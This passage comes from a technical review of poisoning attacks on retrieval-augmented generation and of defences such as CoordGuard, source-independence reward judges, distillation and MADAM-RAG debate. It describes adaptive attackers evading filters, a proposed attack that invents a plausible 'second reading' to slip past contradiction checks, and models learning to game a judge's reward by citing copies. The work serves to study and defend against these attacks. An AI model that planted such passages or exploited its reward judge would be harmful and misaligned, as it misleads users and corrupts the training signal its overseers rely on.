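Li, Guo and Xu also tested attackers who try to hide the group. Rewording the passages made them easier to detect, which fits a method that compares meanings. Asking the language model for less coordinated passages worked better, raising the ASR against the always-remove defence to 29.0%. Another attacker generated several candidate passages and planted those that lowered the group score, which raised the ASR from 18.0% to 21.9%. When the attacker also checked that the chosen passages still misled the reader, the ASR without the defence rose from 59% to 74%, but the ASR with it reached only about 23%.

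Always removing the highest-scoring group withstands these attackers as long as the planted passages still form that group, however low its score. A threshold is easier to evade. With the threshold at the 80th percentile, the adapted passages did no better than before. The 95th percentile interferes least with questions that were not attacked, but it is also the easiest setting for an informed attacker to get past. There, the filter acted on 13% of attacked questions instead of 33%, and the ASR reached 50.5%.

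CoordGuard responds to passages that are close in subject to the question and to one another, whether or not they make the same claim. In one test, the three planted passages supported the same false answer with incompatible evidence, which raised the ASR from 55.8% to 67.8% without the defence but left it at about 14% with it. In a further version, each passage gave a different wrong answer, and a group still formed in 94.4% of cases, with a higher average score than when all three agreed. Because CoordGuard responds to shared subject matter, it is hard to evade by varying the argument, but honest passages also trigger it often.

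None of these attackers optimised passages against the whole system, including the retriever, the encoder and the filter. The tests also left out Divide and Doubt, which got past TrustRAG far more often than PoisonedRAG did. An attacker can also plant more passages. When five planted passages competed for five places, always removing a group still left an ASR of 38.3%, compared with 55.7% without removal.

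All the reader models in these tests had fewer than 10 billion parameters. A larger model might be able to answer correctly from its training after the filter deletes the supporting evidence, or might reject some of the planted claims without the filter. The benefit and harm measured here therefore can't be applied directly to the models in current search products.

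## Training models to count independent sources

Voting and filtering work around the reader's tendency to favour repeated claims. A developer could instead train the reader to count five passages with a common origin as one source. Two research groups have trained models for parts of this task. One rewarded answers whose citations have separate origins, and the other made a small model much less sensitive to repeated text. Neither group tested its model on passages that an attacker had written to look independent.

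### Correct answers with one origin

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) audits 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant from the Chinese company Tencent. Every answer had passed the service's automatic check of the final answer, but 85 of them (33.2%) cited several pages that all traced back to one origin. Another 23 had no valid citation and 4 relied on a single page. That leaves 229 answers that seemed to have corroboration, and the 85 with a single origin make up 37% of them.

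The audit covers one service and mostly Chinese text, so the share may differ elsewhere. But the problem is not specific to Yuanbao's model. Zhao and colleagues gave three open-weight models the same questions and pages, and between 52% and 84% of their answers had no valid citation, only one source or only one origin. (The comparable figure for Yuanbao was 44%, but its answers had already passed the answer check.)

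Counting copies of a report as independent evidence makes a conclusion look more certain than it is. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) kept the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of independent origins from 1 to 16. A method that treated every report as independent was overconfident when there were few origins. As the number of origins rose, its results approached those of a method that accounted for origins, and the two methods' results matched when every report had its own origin.

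Developers often use reinforcement learning to train search agents, which are models that run their own searches. A program scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the score depends only on the final answer, the evidence behind it doesn't affect the score. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with four answers that all correctly give the year 1945. One cites two pages with separate origins, one cites three pages with the same origin, one ignores a page that contradicts the answer, and one cites that contradicting page as support.

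All four answers receive a reward of 1. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same question. Here the average is also 1, so training favours none of them. A reward based only on whether the answer is correct cannot penalise reliance on copies unless the copied claim is false, and ordinary training questions may include few such cases.

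Rewarding correct citations solves only part of the problem, because three reprints of one press release can all be cited correctly without being independent sources. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) breaks a complex question into simple requirements and rewards the agent for meeting each one with a correct citation. Agents trained on this reward together with an answer reward did better on several tests than agents trained on answers alone.

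### Six checks in order

Zhao and colleagues use a language model as a judge. It reads the question, the retrieved pages and the answer with its citations, then makes up to six checks, stopping at the first one the answer fails. The answer's label is the number of the check it failed, or 7 if it passed all six.

| Check | What the answer must do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Cite a real page on the right subject for its main claim |
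| 2 | Cite at least two pages that support the claim |
| 3 | Cite pages that trace back to at least two origins |
| 4 | Notice any conflict between the retrieved pages |
| 5 | If the pages agree, summarise them without overstating or understating; if they conflict, state which source supports which side |
| 6 | If the pages conflict, weigh them sensibly by authority, date and consistency |

For the third check, the judge traces each cited page's support for the claim to its origin. A reprint or a paraphrase with no reporting of its own has the same origin as its source, and two channels of the same organisation count as one origin. A summary of what "multiple outlets report" adds no origin. Two reporters who each gathered information about one event count as separate origins, as does an analysis that independently verifies an original report. This last rule matches Coady's point that a copy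 adds some evidence if somebody checked it first. An earlier version of the check counted different websites, and nearly every answer passed.

The fourth check covers all the retrieved pages, so an answer cannot pass by leaving a conflicting page out of its citations. Different dates for the same event count as a conflict, but a difference in detail does not. In the Yuanbao audit, 32 of the answers that passed the independence check missed a conflict, and only 22 acknowledged one.

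In the bridge example, three copied passages give 1931 and two independent ones give 1934. An answer of 1931 that cites only the three copies fails the third check and gets a 3. An answer of 1934 that cites the two independent passages, states which sources support each date and gives a sound reason for its choice can get a 7. If the judge recognises the copies, a reward based on these labels would therefore favour 1934, as the odds calculation does, even though fewer passages support it.

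### Training a small judge

Real answers contain too few examples of the later checks to train a judge. Only five of the 256 Yuanbao answers handled a conflict correctly to the end. Zhao and colleagues therefore took real questions with their retrieved pages, added pages where necessary (such as a reprint or a report that disagreed), and rewrote the answers to fail at a chosen check.

The added pages could have revealed the labels, much as replaced names did in Hong and colleagues' training data. At first, a simple rule based on date format, clean text and length caught 90.5% of the added pages with no false alarms. It caught none after the researchers matched each added page's formatting to that of its neighbours, placed the page at a random position and added the same number of pages to every set.

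They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, in two stages. They first trained it on the written reasoning of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, using only the cases where the larger model reached the right verdict. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts. The table shows how often each version gave exactly the right label on 1,160 test answers.

| Training | Exact label |
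|---|---|
| None | 38.3% |
| Learning from written reasoning | 54.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 73.5% |
| Both | 83.9% |

GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model with 80 times as many parameters, scored 86.6% without special training but wrote about six times as much text for each judgement. A small judge is more practical for providing rewards, because training calls it hundreds of thousands of times.

The judge may score below 83.9% on real answers. Zhao and colleagues built the test answers to fit one label each, had other models check them, and then had human experts remove the ones whose labels they disputed. Borderline cases were probably the most likely to be removed.

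### Rewarding independent citations

Zhao and colleagues then used the trained judge to supply the reward for another model, Qwen3-8B. They fixed the question and the retrieved pages, so the model could change only its answer. The reward was

reward = (label − 1) / 6

which runs from 0 for a label of 1 to 1 for a label of 7. It included nothing for getting the answer right. After 200 training steps, a different judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the answers to 512 questions. The mean label rose from 2.83 to 4.19.

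| Result | Answers before training | Answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| No valid citation or only one source (label 1 or 2) | 228 | 24 |
| Several sources with one origin (3) | 123 | 172 |
| Missed a conflict (4) | 63 | 110 |
| Failed a later check (5 or 6) | 73 | 156 |
| Passed every check (7) | 25 | 50 |

The number of answers that cited separate origins nearly doubled, from 161 to 316, but much of the improvement came from the model learning to cite at least two pages. Among answers that cited at least two pages, the share with only one origin fell from 43% to 35%, although the number of answers with only one origin rose.

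The reward may explain the increase. An answer that cites one page gets a label of 2 and a reward of 0.17. If it also cites a copy of that page, it gets a label of 3 and a reward of 0.33, although the copy adds no evidence. When the retrieved pages all have the same origin, the model therefore gets a higher reward for citing copies than for citing the source once. A scale that ranked a single citation of the source above citations of several copies would remove this incentive.

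The experiment does not show whether the trained model's answers were correct more often. Zhao and colleagues claim an improvement only in how the answers use evidence, and they recommend combining their judge with a check of the final answer.

### The honest ceiling

If all the pages that support a claim have one origin, no truthful answer can get a label above 3. Zhao and colleagues call this the honest ceiling of the retrieved set. When an answer's label exceeds it, either the judge has missed the common origin or the model has learned to present copies as corroboration.

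They proposed counting the trained model's answers above the ceiling but did not publish the count, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 161 to 316 reflects a better choice of sources. Training gave the model an incentive to exploit the judge's mistakes, since an answer that the judge wrongly credits with two origins earns at least 0.5 instead of 0.33. Scoring the results with a different judge offers some protection, because Gemini may not credit answers that exploit the small judge's mistakes. But both judges follow the same instructions and may make some of the same errors.

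The count would be most useful for comparing answers to the same questions before and after training, among answers that cite at least two pages. Gemini's errors should affect both sets of answers. If the share above the ceiling stayed the same after training, the gain would probably be real, and if it rose, the model would probably have learned to disguise copies.

The ceiling also depends on the judge recognising that passages share an origin. Its instructions are to look for near-identical wording, matching figures or quotations, and credits to the same source. An attacker can avoid all three signs by writing each planted passage as if it reported a separate investigation. The judge would then count three origins instead of one, and an answer that repeated the falsehood could earn the full reward.

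### Making a repeated passage count once

Schuster and colleagues had measured a repetition bias: repeating one account's table influenced models' choices almost as much as adding a table from a second account. To address it, they first tried instructing the models to identify the sources behind each option and assess their credibility, and telling them that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice."

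The instruction weakened the effect of repetition in all four model families, but only Llama 3.1 70B, the largest Llama model, reliably returned to the preferences it had shown without repetition. Schuster and colleagues do not explain why. If the bias comes from a general tendency to predict words that have already appeared, an instruction would only counteract that tendency, whereas training could change it.

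Their training method compares two copies of the same model, Gemma 3 4B. The teacher stays unchanged, and the student learns. Each training example has an original prompt *U*, with two conflicting tables from different sources, and a version *R* in which one table appears twice. The student learns by reducing

*L* = λ · KL(teacher(*U*) ‖ student(*U*)) + (1 − λ) · KL(teacher(*U*) ‖ student(*R*))

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. The first term keeps the student's answers to the original prompts close to the teacher's. The second pushes the student's answers to the repeated versions toward the teacher's answers to the originals. With λ at 0.2, the second term has four times the weight of the first.

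Suppose the teacher gives the government agency's answer a probability of 60%. The student gives the same probability on the original prompt but drops to 25% when the other table appears twice. The first term is zero, the second KL value is 0.27, and the loss is 0.8 × 0.27 = 0.22. If the student instead gives 55% on the repeated version, the loss falls to 0.004. The training teaches the student only to answer as it would have without the extra copy, and never uses a correct answer.

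Schuster and colleagues trained the student on 1,500 prompts about 12 fictional entities, with newspapers and private individuals as sources. They tested it on 361 other entities, with government agencies and social media accounts as sources, two types it had not seen in training. They also prompted the student to consider the sources' credibility, so the results reflect both the training and the prompt. The table shows averages over seven runs, in percentage points.

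| Source that conflicts with the agency | Preference for the agency, before | Preference, after | Shift from repeating the other table, before | Shift, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media account | 3.4 | 9.1 | 33.2 | 7.2 |
| No named source | 29.6 | 21.5 | 45.9 | 9.55 |

In the second row, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2% and the student kept 72.5% of the original preference. Before training, the effect was larger than the preference in each row, so the model favored the repeated table on average. After training, the preference was larger, and the model still favored the agency's answer despite the repetition.

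### What this training cannot do

The student learned to discount exact copies, but Schuster and colleagues do not know whether the method works on more realistic text. If an attacker rewords each planted passage, there is no identical text to discount.

A student that learns to ignore repetition may also not have learned to count independent sources. Two independent sources should shift the odds that a claim is true more than one does, but the experiment did not include a second passage whose author had found the same fact separately. A student that ignored such a passage would avoid the attack but lose genuine corroboration, much as CoordGuard does when it deletes honest groups.

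Missing source names are another difficulty. The student resisted repeated tables with no named source, but those were exact copies too. If two passages differ in wording and neither names a source, the prompt may contain no evidence that one person wrote both.

False source names may do more harm than missing ones. Besides preferring the fictional government agencies, the models favoured newspapers with a higher stated circulation and social media accounts with more followers. An attacker can invent an agency or a circulation figure as easily as the researchers did. The training is meant to preserve such preferences, and it nearly tripled the preference for the agency over the social media account. A planted passage under an official-sounding name might therefore work better on the student than on the original model.

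The models also had to choose between two answers. In a separate test without repetition, Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", which was correct because nothing showed which table was right. The untrained Gemma 3 4B gave it an average probability of 1.3%. The distillation loss compares only the two original answers, so it does not train the student to decline.

### Judging each document and naming the conflict

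A model can also learn to write out its assessment of the evidence before it answers. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, trained four open models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters to do this in three steps:

1. The model marks each document as supporting an answer, partly supporting one or irrelevant. It also notes the key fact and gives a rough quality rating based on the web address.
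2. It assigns the whole set to one of Cattan and colleagues' types: no conflict, complementary information, conflicting opinions, outdated information or misinformation.
3. It writes an answer with citations, or refuses if the evidence is insufficient.

The training mainly improved the decision to refuse. Mishra and colleagues tested the models on 736 questions, 128 of which the documents could not answer, and measured refusals with the F1 score, which falls when a model refuses too often or too rarely. No untrained model scored above 0.429 out of 1, and every trained model scored at least 0.826. When the prompt was short, two models trained on only the final answers did worse on every measure than models trained on the same examples with the written steps included.

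When a question had a single correct answer, however, the trained models gave it more often than the untrained ones in only 7 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, about what chance would produce.

None of the five conflict types covers copies. If every retrieved passage repeats the same planted claim, the correct type is "no conflict", and the first step would probably mark each passage as supporting the answer. Misinformation was also rare, accounting for 20 of the 943 training and validation examples. The first step judges documents one at a time, but finding a common origin requires comparing them. A step that grouped the documents by origin, like the third check in Zhao and colleagues' judge, could go before the choice of conflict type, but Mishra and colleagues did not include one.

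### Shortcuts learned about trusted sources

Rewards for correct answers can also teach a model to misuse information about sources. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, studied models that receive a claim, several pieces of evidence and a label stating how far to trust each source. They swapped the "high" and "low" labels without changing the evidence. Among verdicts made with at least 70% confidence, 4% to 23% changed for Qwen3 models, and up to 50% changed for Veri-R1, an existing fact-checking model trained by reinforcement learning.

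One claim was that people had not practised social distancing at the funeral of civil rights leader John Lewis, and the evidence included a Facebook post that contradicted it. When the post's label changed from low to high, a trained 4-billion-parameter model switched from supporting the claim to refuting it, with 95% confidence both times.

Su, Yang and Zhang hold that labels should affect a model's confidence and its decision to search further, but never its verdict. That rule is stricter than the odds calculation, in which a witness right 90% of the time should outweigh one right 60% of the time. Some of the changed verdicts may therefore be reasonable, including many of the switches to "not enough information". A reversal is harder to defend when the swap only lowers trust in the evidence. As long as a source is right more often than not, lower trust brings the odds closer to even but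 cannot turn support into refutation. Swaps that only lowered trust accounted for 74% of the trained 4-billion-parameter model's reversals.

The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter model with rewards for correct verdicts, proper formatting and citations, but none for its use of the labels. The share of confident verdicts that changed with the labels rose from 10.5% to 15.0%, while accuracy fell from 67.0% to 65.1%. The training data may have encouraged the model to rely on the labels, since the correct verdict was "refutes" for every claim with a low-trust source. A model could earn rewards by associating the low-trust label with that verdict, just as Li and colleagues' models learned to favour newspapers that usually agreed with other texts.

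Stating the rule in the prompt made the results worse. It raised the share of changed verdicts in 14 of 15 comparisons, mostly because the prompt also advised the model not to commit itself when only low-trust evidence was available. Training on each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with swapped labels but the same correct verdict, lowered the share from 8.9% to 7.8% in the 4-billion-parameter model but made no detectable difference in the 8-billion-parameter model.

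## Questions that have several correct answers

Most of the defences described so far look for one answer and discard the rest. When a question has several correct answers, they can discard correct ones along with planted ones. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to test Astute RAG, which weighs the retrieved passages against the model's own memory (see "Defences that take a vote among passages"). Astute RAG raised accuracy against misinformation from 21.0% to 34.0% but cut accuracy on ambiguous questions from 51.5% to 15.0%. A system can often recognise a second correct answer by checking which person, date or definition each passage concerns, but an attacker who knows this can present a falsehood as a second correct answer.

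### How a defence loses the professor

In the Jordan example, two of the five passages give 1963 for the basketball player, one gives the false year 1998, and one gives 1956, the professor's year. A majority vote returns 1963 and omits the professor's year. Retrieving more passages would probably increase the lead of 1963 over 1956, because far more pages discuss the player.

RobustRAG's keyword count can't separate the two minority years either. 1956 and 1998 each get one vote, so a threshold of one keeps both and a threshold of two removes both. ReliabilityRAG's result depends on how the reader model words its answers. "1963" and "1956" contradict each other as bare answers to one question, so the system would keep the two passages that agree on 1963 and drop the one about the professor. If the reader model wrote "Michael I. Jordan, the professor, was born in 1956", there would be no contradiction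 and the system would keep that passage.

A filter that deletes similar passages could make the opposite mistake. The three passages that date the player's birth probably resemble one another more than they resemble the university page. CoordGuard might delete all three, leaving the reader with the professor's birth year and an article about shoes. This is the problem of benign agreement described in "Defences that treat close agreement as a warning".

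Conflict detectors react to ambiguous questions. *ConflictRAG* (2026) reports detecting more than one conflict for about 68% of 1,000 ambiguous questions. This does no harm if the system then explains the conflicts. However, one method the paper uses for comparison keeps only passages that are consistent with one another, which could remove a correct answer.

Ambiguity also distorts measurements of attacks. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) had a language model invent a wrong answer to each of a set of Natural Questions, then had GPT-5-mini check the answers with web search. Korn dropped 229 questions because the invented answer was also valid. If such a question is kept, an attack counts as successful when the system gives that valid answer. Other researchers also used language models to invent false answers, so some of their attack success rates (ASRs) may be slightly too high. This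 could account for part of the 6.4% ASR that Li, Guo and Xu measured with no planted passage in the retrieved set.

### AmbigDocs

Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) built *AmbigDocs*, a large test of whether models can keep apart people and things with the same name. They started from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the subjects that share a name. For each name, they looked for two 100-word passages about different subjects. The longest run of words the passages shared had to be four to nine words, because passages with a longer one were usually almost identical. GPT-4, and later a smaller model trained on its output, wrote a question that the two passages answer differently. Another model then searched the pages on the remaining subjects for further answers. One question is which state Judge Day was born in, and the pages on three judges of that name give Alabama, Ohio and Rhode Island.

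The result was 36,098 questions with an average of 2.92 answers each. When the researchers checked 100 of them by hand, they found incorrect answers in 4% and a passage that discussed several of the subjects in 2%.

They sort replies into five types. The examples here use the Jordan question.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Complete | The basketball player was born in 1963 and Michael I. Jordan, the professor, in 1956. |
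| Partial | The basketball player was born in 1963. |
| Ambiguous | 1963. |
| Merged | Michael Jordan was born in 1963 and 1956. |
| No answer | The documents do not settle this. |

Lee and colleagues consider the merged answer the worst because it can mislead the reader about every person it describes. They do not rank the partial, ambiguous and missing answers, since the best choice depends on the question. If nearly everyone who asks means the basketball player, a plain "1963" is more useful than no answer.

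With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 gave a complete answer to 58% of the questions and Mistral 7B to 43%. Both did worse without the examples. The models were given only passages that contained a valid answer, so they had no false answers to reject. A model could do well on AmbigDocs by repeating every answer it found, but the same behavior would lead it to repeat an attacker's false answers.

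### RAMDocs

Wang and colleagues designed RAMDocs to prevent this. They took 500 questions from AmbigDocs and kept one to three correct answers for each, 2.20 on average. For each answer, they used a search engine to find one to three supporting documents. They then added zero to two documents with a false answer and zero to two that were irrelevant or of poor quality. Questions have 5.53 documents on average, of which 3.84 support a correct answer, 0.61 support a false one and 1.08 are noise.

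The uneven support penalises a system that follows the majority, and the false documents penalise one that repeats everything. A reply counts as correct only if it includes every correct answer and no false one. It doesn't have to match each answer to the right person, however, so "1963 and 1956" would pass, although Lee and colleagues consider this kind of merged answer the worst.

Wang and colleagues made each false document by replacing the correct answer in a retrieved document with a plausible wrong one. A false document about a person's year of birth therefore gives a different year for the same person, rather than describing a second person. False documents are also a small minority on average, so the main test provides little evidence about an attacker who controls most of the retrieved set.

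### MADAM-RAG

The same paper introduces MADAM-RAG, in which several copies of a language model debate the answer. For each question, the system works as follows:

1. It assigns each retrieved document to a separate agent, which is a copy of the model with its own prompt. The agent answers the question from that document alone and explains its reasoning.
2. An aggregator, which is another copy of the model, reads all the replies. It lists every answer that it considers correct and explains why.
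3. Each agent receives the aggregator's list and explanation, rereads its own document and either keeps its answer or changes it.
4. The aggregator summarises the new replies. The process stops when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds.

If *r*ᵢ(*t*) is the reply of agent *i* in round *t*, then

*r*ᵢ(*t*) = model(*q*, *d*ᵢ, *y*(*t* − 1), *e*(*t* − 1))

where *q* is the question, *d*ᵢ the agent's document, and *y* and *e* the aggregator's answer and explanation from the previous round. In the first round, the agent sees only *q* and *d*ᵢ. The professor's page therefore gets a full hearing even if ten other pages discuss the player.

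Wang and colleagues' version of the Jordan question has four documents, and the agents first answer 1963, 1956, 1998 and "unknown". The aggregator can keep 1963 and 1956 because they concern different men, and reject 1998 because it contradicts 1963 for the same man. But only one document gives 1963 and one gives 1998, so the aggregator can't tell by counting which of the player's two years is wrong. Its instructions include this example with 1963 already marked as correct. For a less famous person, the aggregator would have to rely on the model's memory, on details in the documents or on chance.

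### What the scores show

Wang and colleagues compared MADAM-RAG with three other methods on RAMDocs, AmbigDocs and FaithEval. FaithEval is an existing test set in which the documents conflict but each question has one correct answer. The table shows the percentage of replies that met the strict standard.

| Model | Method | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | No documents | 26.7 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
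| | All documents in one prompt | 27.3 | 54.2 | 32.6 |
| | Astute RAG | 37.1 | 46.8 | 31.8 |
| | MADAM-RAG | 43.1 | 58.2 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | No documents | 26.4 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| | All documents in one prompt | 38.5 | 41.2 | 20.6 |
| | Astute RAG | 44.6 | 39.8 | 20.8 |
| | MADAM-RAG | 57.7 | 52.7 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No documents | 31.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| | All documents in one prompt | 21.0 | 51.5 | 25.0 |
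| | Astute RAG | 34.0 | 15.0 | 13.0 |
| | MADAM-RAG | 38.5 | 63.0 | 28.0 |

With GPT-4o-mini, Astute RAG scored 13 points higher than the plain prompt on FaithEval and 36.5 points lower on AmbigDocs. On a mixture of these two kinds of question, it would do better overall only if fewer than about 26% were ambiguous (13/49.5). Its 34.0% on FaithEval is only slightly better than the 31.0% that GPT-4o-mini scored with no documents, so much of the gain may come from ignoring the documents.

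The loss occurred even though the final prompt told the model to select every well-supported answer. One possible reason is that the model usually remembers only one answer, which can lead it to favor one group of passages over the others. GPT-4o-mini gave all the correct answers from memory to only 1% of the AmbigDocs questions. The trade-off was much smaller with the other two models, as Astute RAG lost 7.4 points on AmbigDocs with Llama and 1.4 with Qwen.

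MADAM-RAG had the highest score in every comparison, but its lead on RAMDocs was small. With Llama, it beat the plain prompt by 1.8 points, or nine questions out of 500. The GPT-4o-mini scores probably come from fewer questions, because a score of 2.5% would mean 12.5 correct answers out of 500. These scores are all multiples of 0.5, which would fit a sample of 200. If so, MADAM-RAG's 3-point lead with GPT-4o-mini amounts to six questions.

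Further rounds of debate also made little difference to precision, the share of listed answers that are correct. With the aggregator, precision on RAMDocs rose from 67.4% after one round to 68.6% after three, while the share of correct answers that the reply included tended to fall slightly. Wang and colleagues accept this tradeoff because they consider repeating misinformation worse than missing a correct answer.

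### Uneven support and repeated falsehoods

Two controlled tests with Llama 3.3 70B separate the difficulties that RAMDocs combines. Each used 200 questions with two correct answers.

In one test, each question had two correct answers and all the documents were accurate. One answer always had a single supporting document, and the other had one, two or three. As the support became more uneven, the scores of the plain prompt and Astute RAG fell, by up to 8% for the plain prompt. MADAM-RAG's score fell less. With no false documents present, the extra documents alone must have led the model to drop a correct answer.

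The other test gave each correct answer one document and then added one, two or three documents that stated the same falsehood. The scores of the plain prompt and Astute RAG fell by 46%. MADAM-RAG also did worse with more false documents, but scored highest at each level. At the highest level, three of the five documents stated the falsehood, the same poison occupancy at which the voting defences failed completely. A majority vote there would choose the falsehood and drop both correct answers.

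### Where the scores stand in 2026

Wang and colleagues tested three models, all from 2024, and their best score was 34.4%, with Llama 3.3 70B. Newer work that uses RAMDocs changes the task, so it is unclear how well current models would do on the original one. In *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, for example, He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026) ask models which claims to delete from an inconsistent set to make the rest consistent. Models that judged the whole set at once deleted far more valid claims than a method that first located the smallest conflicting groups of claims.

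Korn's results suggest that a newer model doesn't by itself make debate work. Korn rebuilt MADAM-RAG with GPT-5-mini and tested it on 921 questions from Natural Questions, with ten passages for each. With no planted passages, it answered 56.6% correctly, compared with 92.0% for the same model given all the passages in one prompt. It gave no definite answer to 41.4% of the questions, usually because it presented two answers without choosing between them.

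Korn then planted one passage per question. The CorruptRAG passage, which calls the correct answer outdated, was retrieved for nearly every question. The attack success rate (ASR) over all attacked questions was 51.9% with debate and 83.0% without it. Debate did not help against a plain false passage. Among questions where the retriever returned that passage, the ASR was 53.2% with debate and 52.1% without it.

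Korn warns that the rebuilt version may understate how well the method works. Agents in the rebuilt version read one another's replies directly, as in the published code, whereas the paper describes them reading the aggregator's summary. Some of the undecided replies may also have been reasonable, because Korn removed questions only when one particular alternative answer was valid.

### Three signals

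A system needs some way to treat 1956 differently from 1998. One signal is whether the answers concern different people, as 1963 and 1956 do, or different dates or definitions. Cattan and colleagues give an example of different definitions with the question "Who has the biggest airport?" The answer is King Fahd International in Saudi Arabia by land area and Atlanta by number of passengers.

Another signal is whether the answers are compatible once the reader spells out these details. Cattan and colleagues' annotators asked whether one person could agree with all the answers at once. A person can accept that the player was born in 1963 and the professor in 1956, though not that one man was born in both years. The years 1963 and 1998 still conflict after the reader adds the same details.

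The remaining signal is whether the sources are independent. This helps in choosing between 1963 and 1998, which are conflicting answers about the same fact, but helps little with 1956, which conflicts with neither. Requiring two independent sources for every answer would remove the professor's answer. Correct answers with little support are common. In RAMDocs, a correct answer has an average of 1.77 supporting documents.

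To combine these signals, a system could first rewrite each passage's answer as a full claim that names the person, date and definition. It could then group the claims by subject, look for contradictions only within each group, and use independent sources to settle them. In the Jordan example, the player's group contains 1963 twice and 1998 once, and the professor's contains only 1956. If the two passages with 1963 are independent, the system returns both correct years, 1963 and 1956.

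The rewriting step is difficult. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) extracts an answer from each document and then groups the answers by fixed rules. On a Chinese-English test set derived from RAMDocs, it did better than a single model call. But a simple rule-based extractor got every question right, which showed that the documents followed templates. On versions reworded in more natural language, *X-MADAM-RAG* did worse than a single model call.

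Dates are also hard for models to use, even when every document has one. For *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026) wrote 568 questions about invented company facts. Each question came with a correct document and others that were false, outdated or irrelevant, and only the date showed which were outdated. Three small models answered between 11% and 18% of the questions correctly when given five documents, and between 7% and 11% when given ten. The researchers invented the facts because they suspected that models could resolve conflicts from memory in tests such as AmbigDocs.

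Checking claims in pairs can miss contradictions. He and colleagues prove that every pair in a set of claims can be compatible even though the whole set is not. If Ann is older than Ben, Ben is older than Carl and Carl is older than Ann, any two of the statements can be true but not all three. They propose deleting the fewest claims needed to make the rest consistent, which would keep the professor's year. Within one group, however, this acts like a majority vote, so if three planted claims contradict one honest claim, it deletes the honest one.

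### An attacker who invents a second reading

The three signals work against an attacker who contradicts the truth, but an attacker could instead write a passage that adds to it. The discussion of this attack below is reasoning, not an experimental result. RAMDocs does not test the attack because its false documents change the answer but keep the same person.

Suppose the bridge in the earlier example opened in 1934, and an attacker wants people to believe it opened in 1931. The attacker could plant passages stating that the bridge opened to pedestrians in 1931 and to cars in 1934, which avoids denying the 1934 date. An attacker could use the same method on the Jordan question by inventing a painter named Michael Jordan, born in 1998.

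| Passage | Different person, date or definition? | Compatible once spelled out? | Independent sources? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor born in 1956 | Yes | Yes | One source |
| Player born in 1998 | No | No | One source |
| Three planted passages on an invented painter | Yes | Yes | One, posing as three |
| Three planted passages on the bridge's opening to pedestrians | Yes | Yes | One, posing as three |

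The attack fully satisfies the first two signals. No honest page is likely to say that the painter does not exist, so a contradiction check would find nothing. Only the number of independent sources could count against the planted passages, and it would count equally against the professor. If the attacker words each passage as a separate report, the painter would even appear to have more support than the professor.

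The version that gives a false reading based on dates is the closest to an attack researchers have tested, CorruptRAG. In Zhurekbay and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 was more vulnerable to CorruptRAG than to any other attack. A system designed to prefer the newest information would follow such a passage.

The harm depends on what the user is asking. Someone who wants to know about the basketball player can ignore an invented painter, but someone who asks when the bridge opened might well accept 1931. The usual measurements could also miss the attack. A reply that gives both dates counts as a successful attack under Zou and colleagues' rule, which requires only that the false answer appear, but not under Chen and colleagues' rule, which also requires the correct answer to be absent.

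A partial defence would be to search separately for the supposed second reading. A real professor usually appears on other pages, such as a staff list or conference record, and a bridge's separate opening to pedestrians might appear in an old newspaper. The attacker would have to plant these pages too. The check would still fail for obscure people and events because few genuine pages about them exist.

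### Disagreements that occur naturally

Falsehoods that researchers insert may differ from the disagreements people meet on the web. Models have trouble with these natural disagreements too, even without an attacker. For example, models often failed to recognise or handle the Wikipedia contradictions in *WikiContradict*.

Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus or Conflict?*, tested whether models can tell which answers to a question conflict. From collections of climate and health claims that researchers had already matched with evidence, they chose claims that some sources supported and others refuted. Annotators turned these into questions and marked each pair of answers as conflicting or compatible. For example, 0.45°C and 0.8°C are conflicting answers to how much warming greenhouse gases caused, while dogs, cats and ferrets are all correct answers to which pets can test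 positive for the virus that causes COVID-19. The dataset has 269 questions with conflicting answers and 408 without.

The eight models in the test, which included o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rarely gave answers that were not in the sources, but they left out correct ones and confused conflicting pairs of answers with compatible ones. They avoided conflicts by choosing one answer, inventing a way to reconcile the two, or declining to reply. While preparing the data, the researchers also noticed that even strong models reported conflicts where there were none. Between 1 and 17 pieces of evidence backed each answer, so support was at least as uneven as in RAMDocs.

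Cattan and colleagues' data from Google searches include 115 questions with several compatible answers. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash handled 83.3% of these in the intended way. Its most common mistake was to give only one of the correct answers. Describing the possible types of conflict in the prompt lowered the rate to 78.1%, although it raised the rate for contested opinions from 36.2% to 69.8%. When the prompt named the correct type, the rate for compatible answers rose to 94.7%. A general warning about conflict may therefore lead a model to treat compatible answers as conflicting.

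Defences that choose one answer appear to do better on questions with only one correct answer. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested several on 100 unambiguous questions for which Google's results disagreed. With GPT-4o-mini, ordinary RAG answered 48% correctly, Astute RAG 50%, ReliabilityRAG 56% and the paper's own method 59%. With so few questions, differences of a few points could be due to chance, but none of the defences reduced accuracy here, whereas Astute RAG did on AmbigDocs.

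### One answer, several answers or none

The best reply depends on whether a second answer is correct, and the system often can't be sure. The table compares the possible replies in both cases.

| Reply | If the second answer is correct | If an attacker planted it |
|---|---|---|
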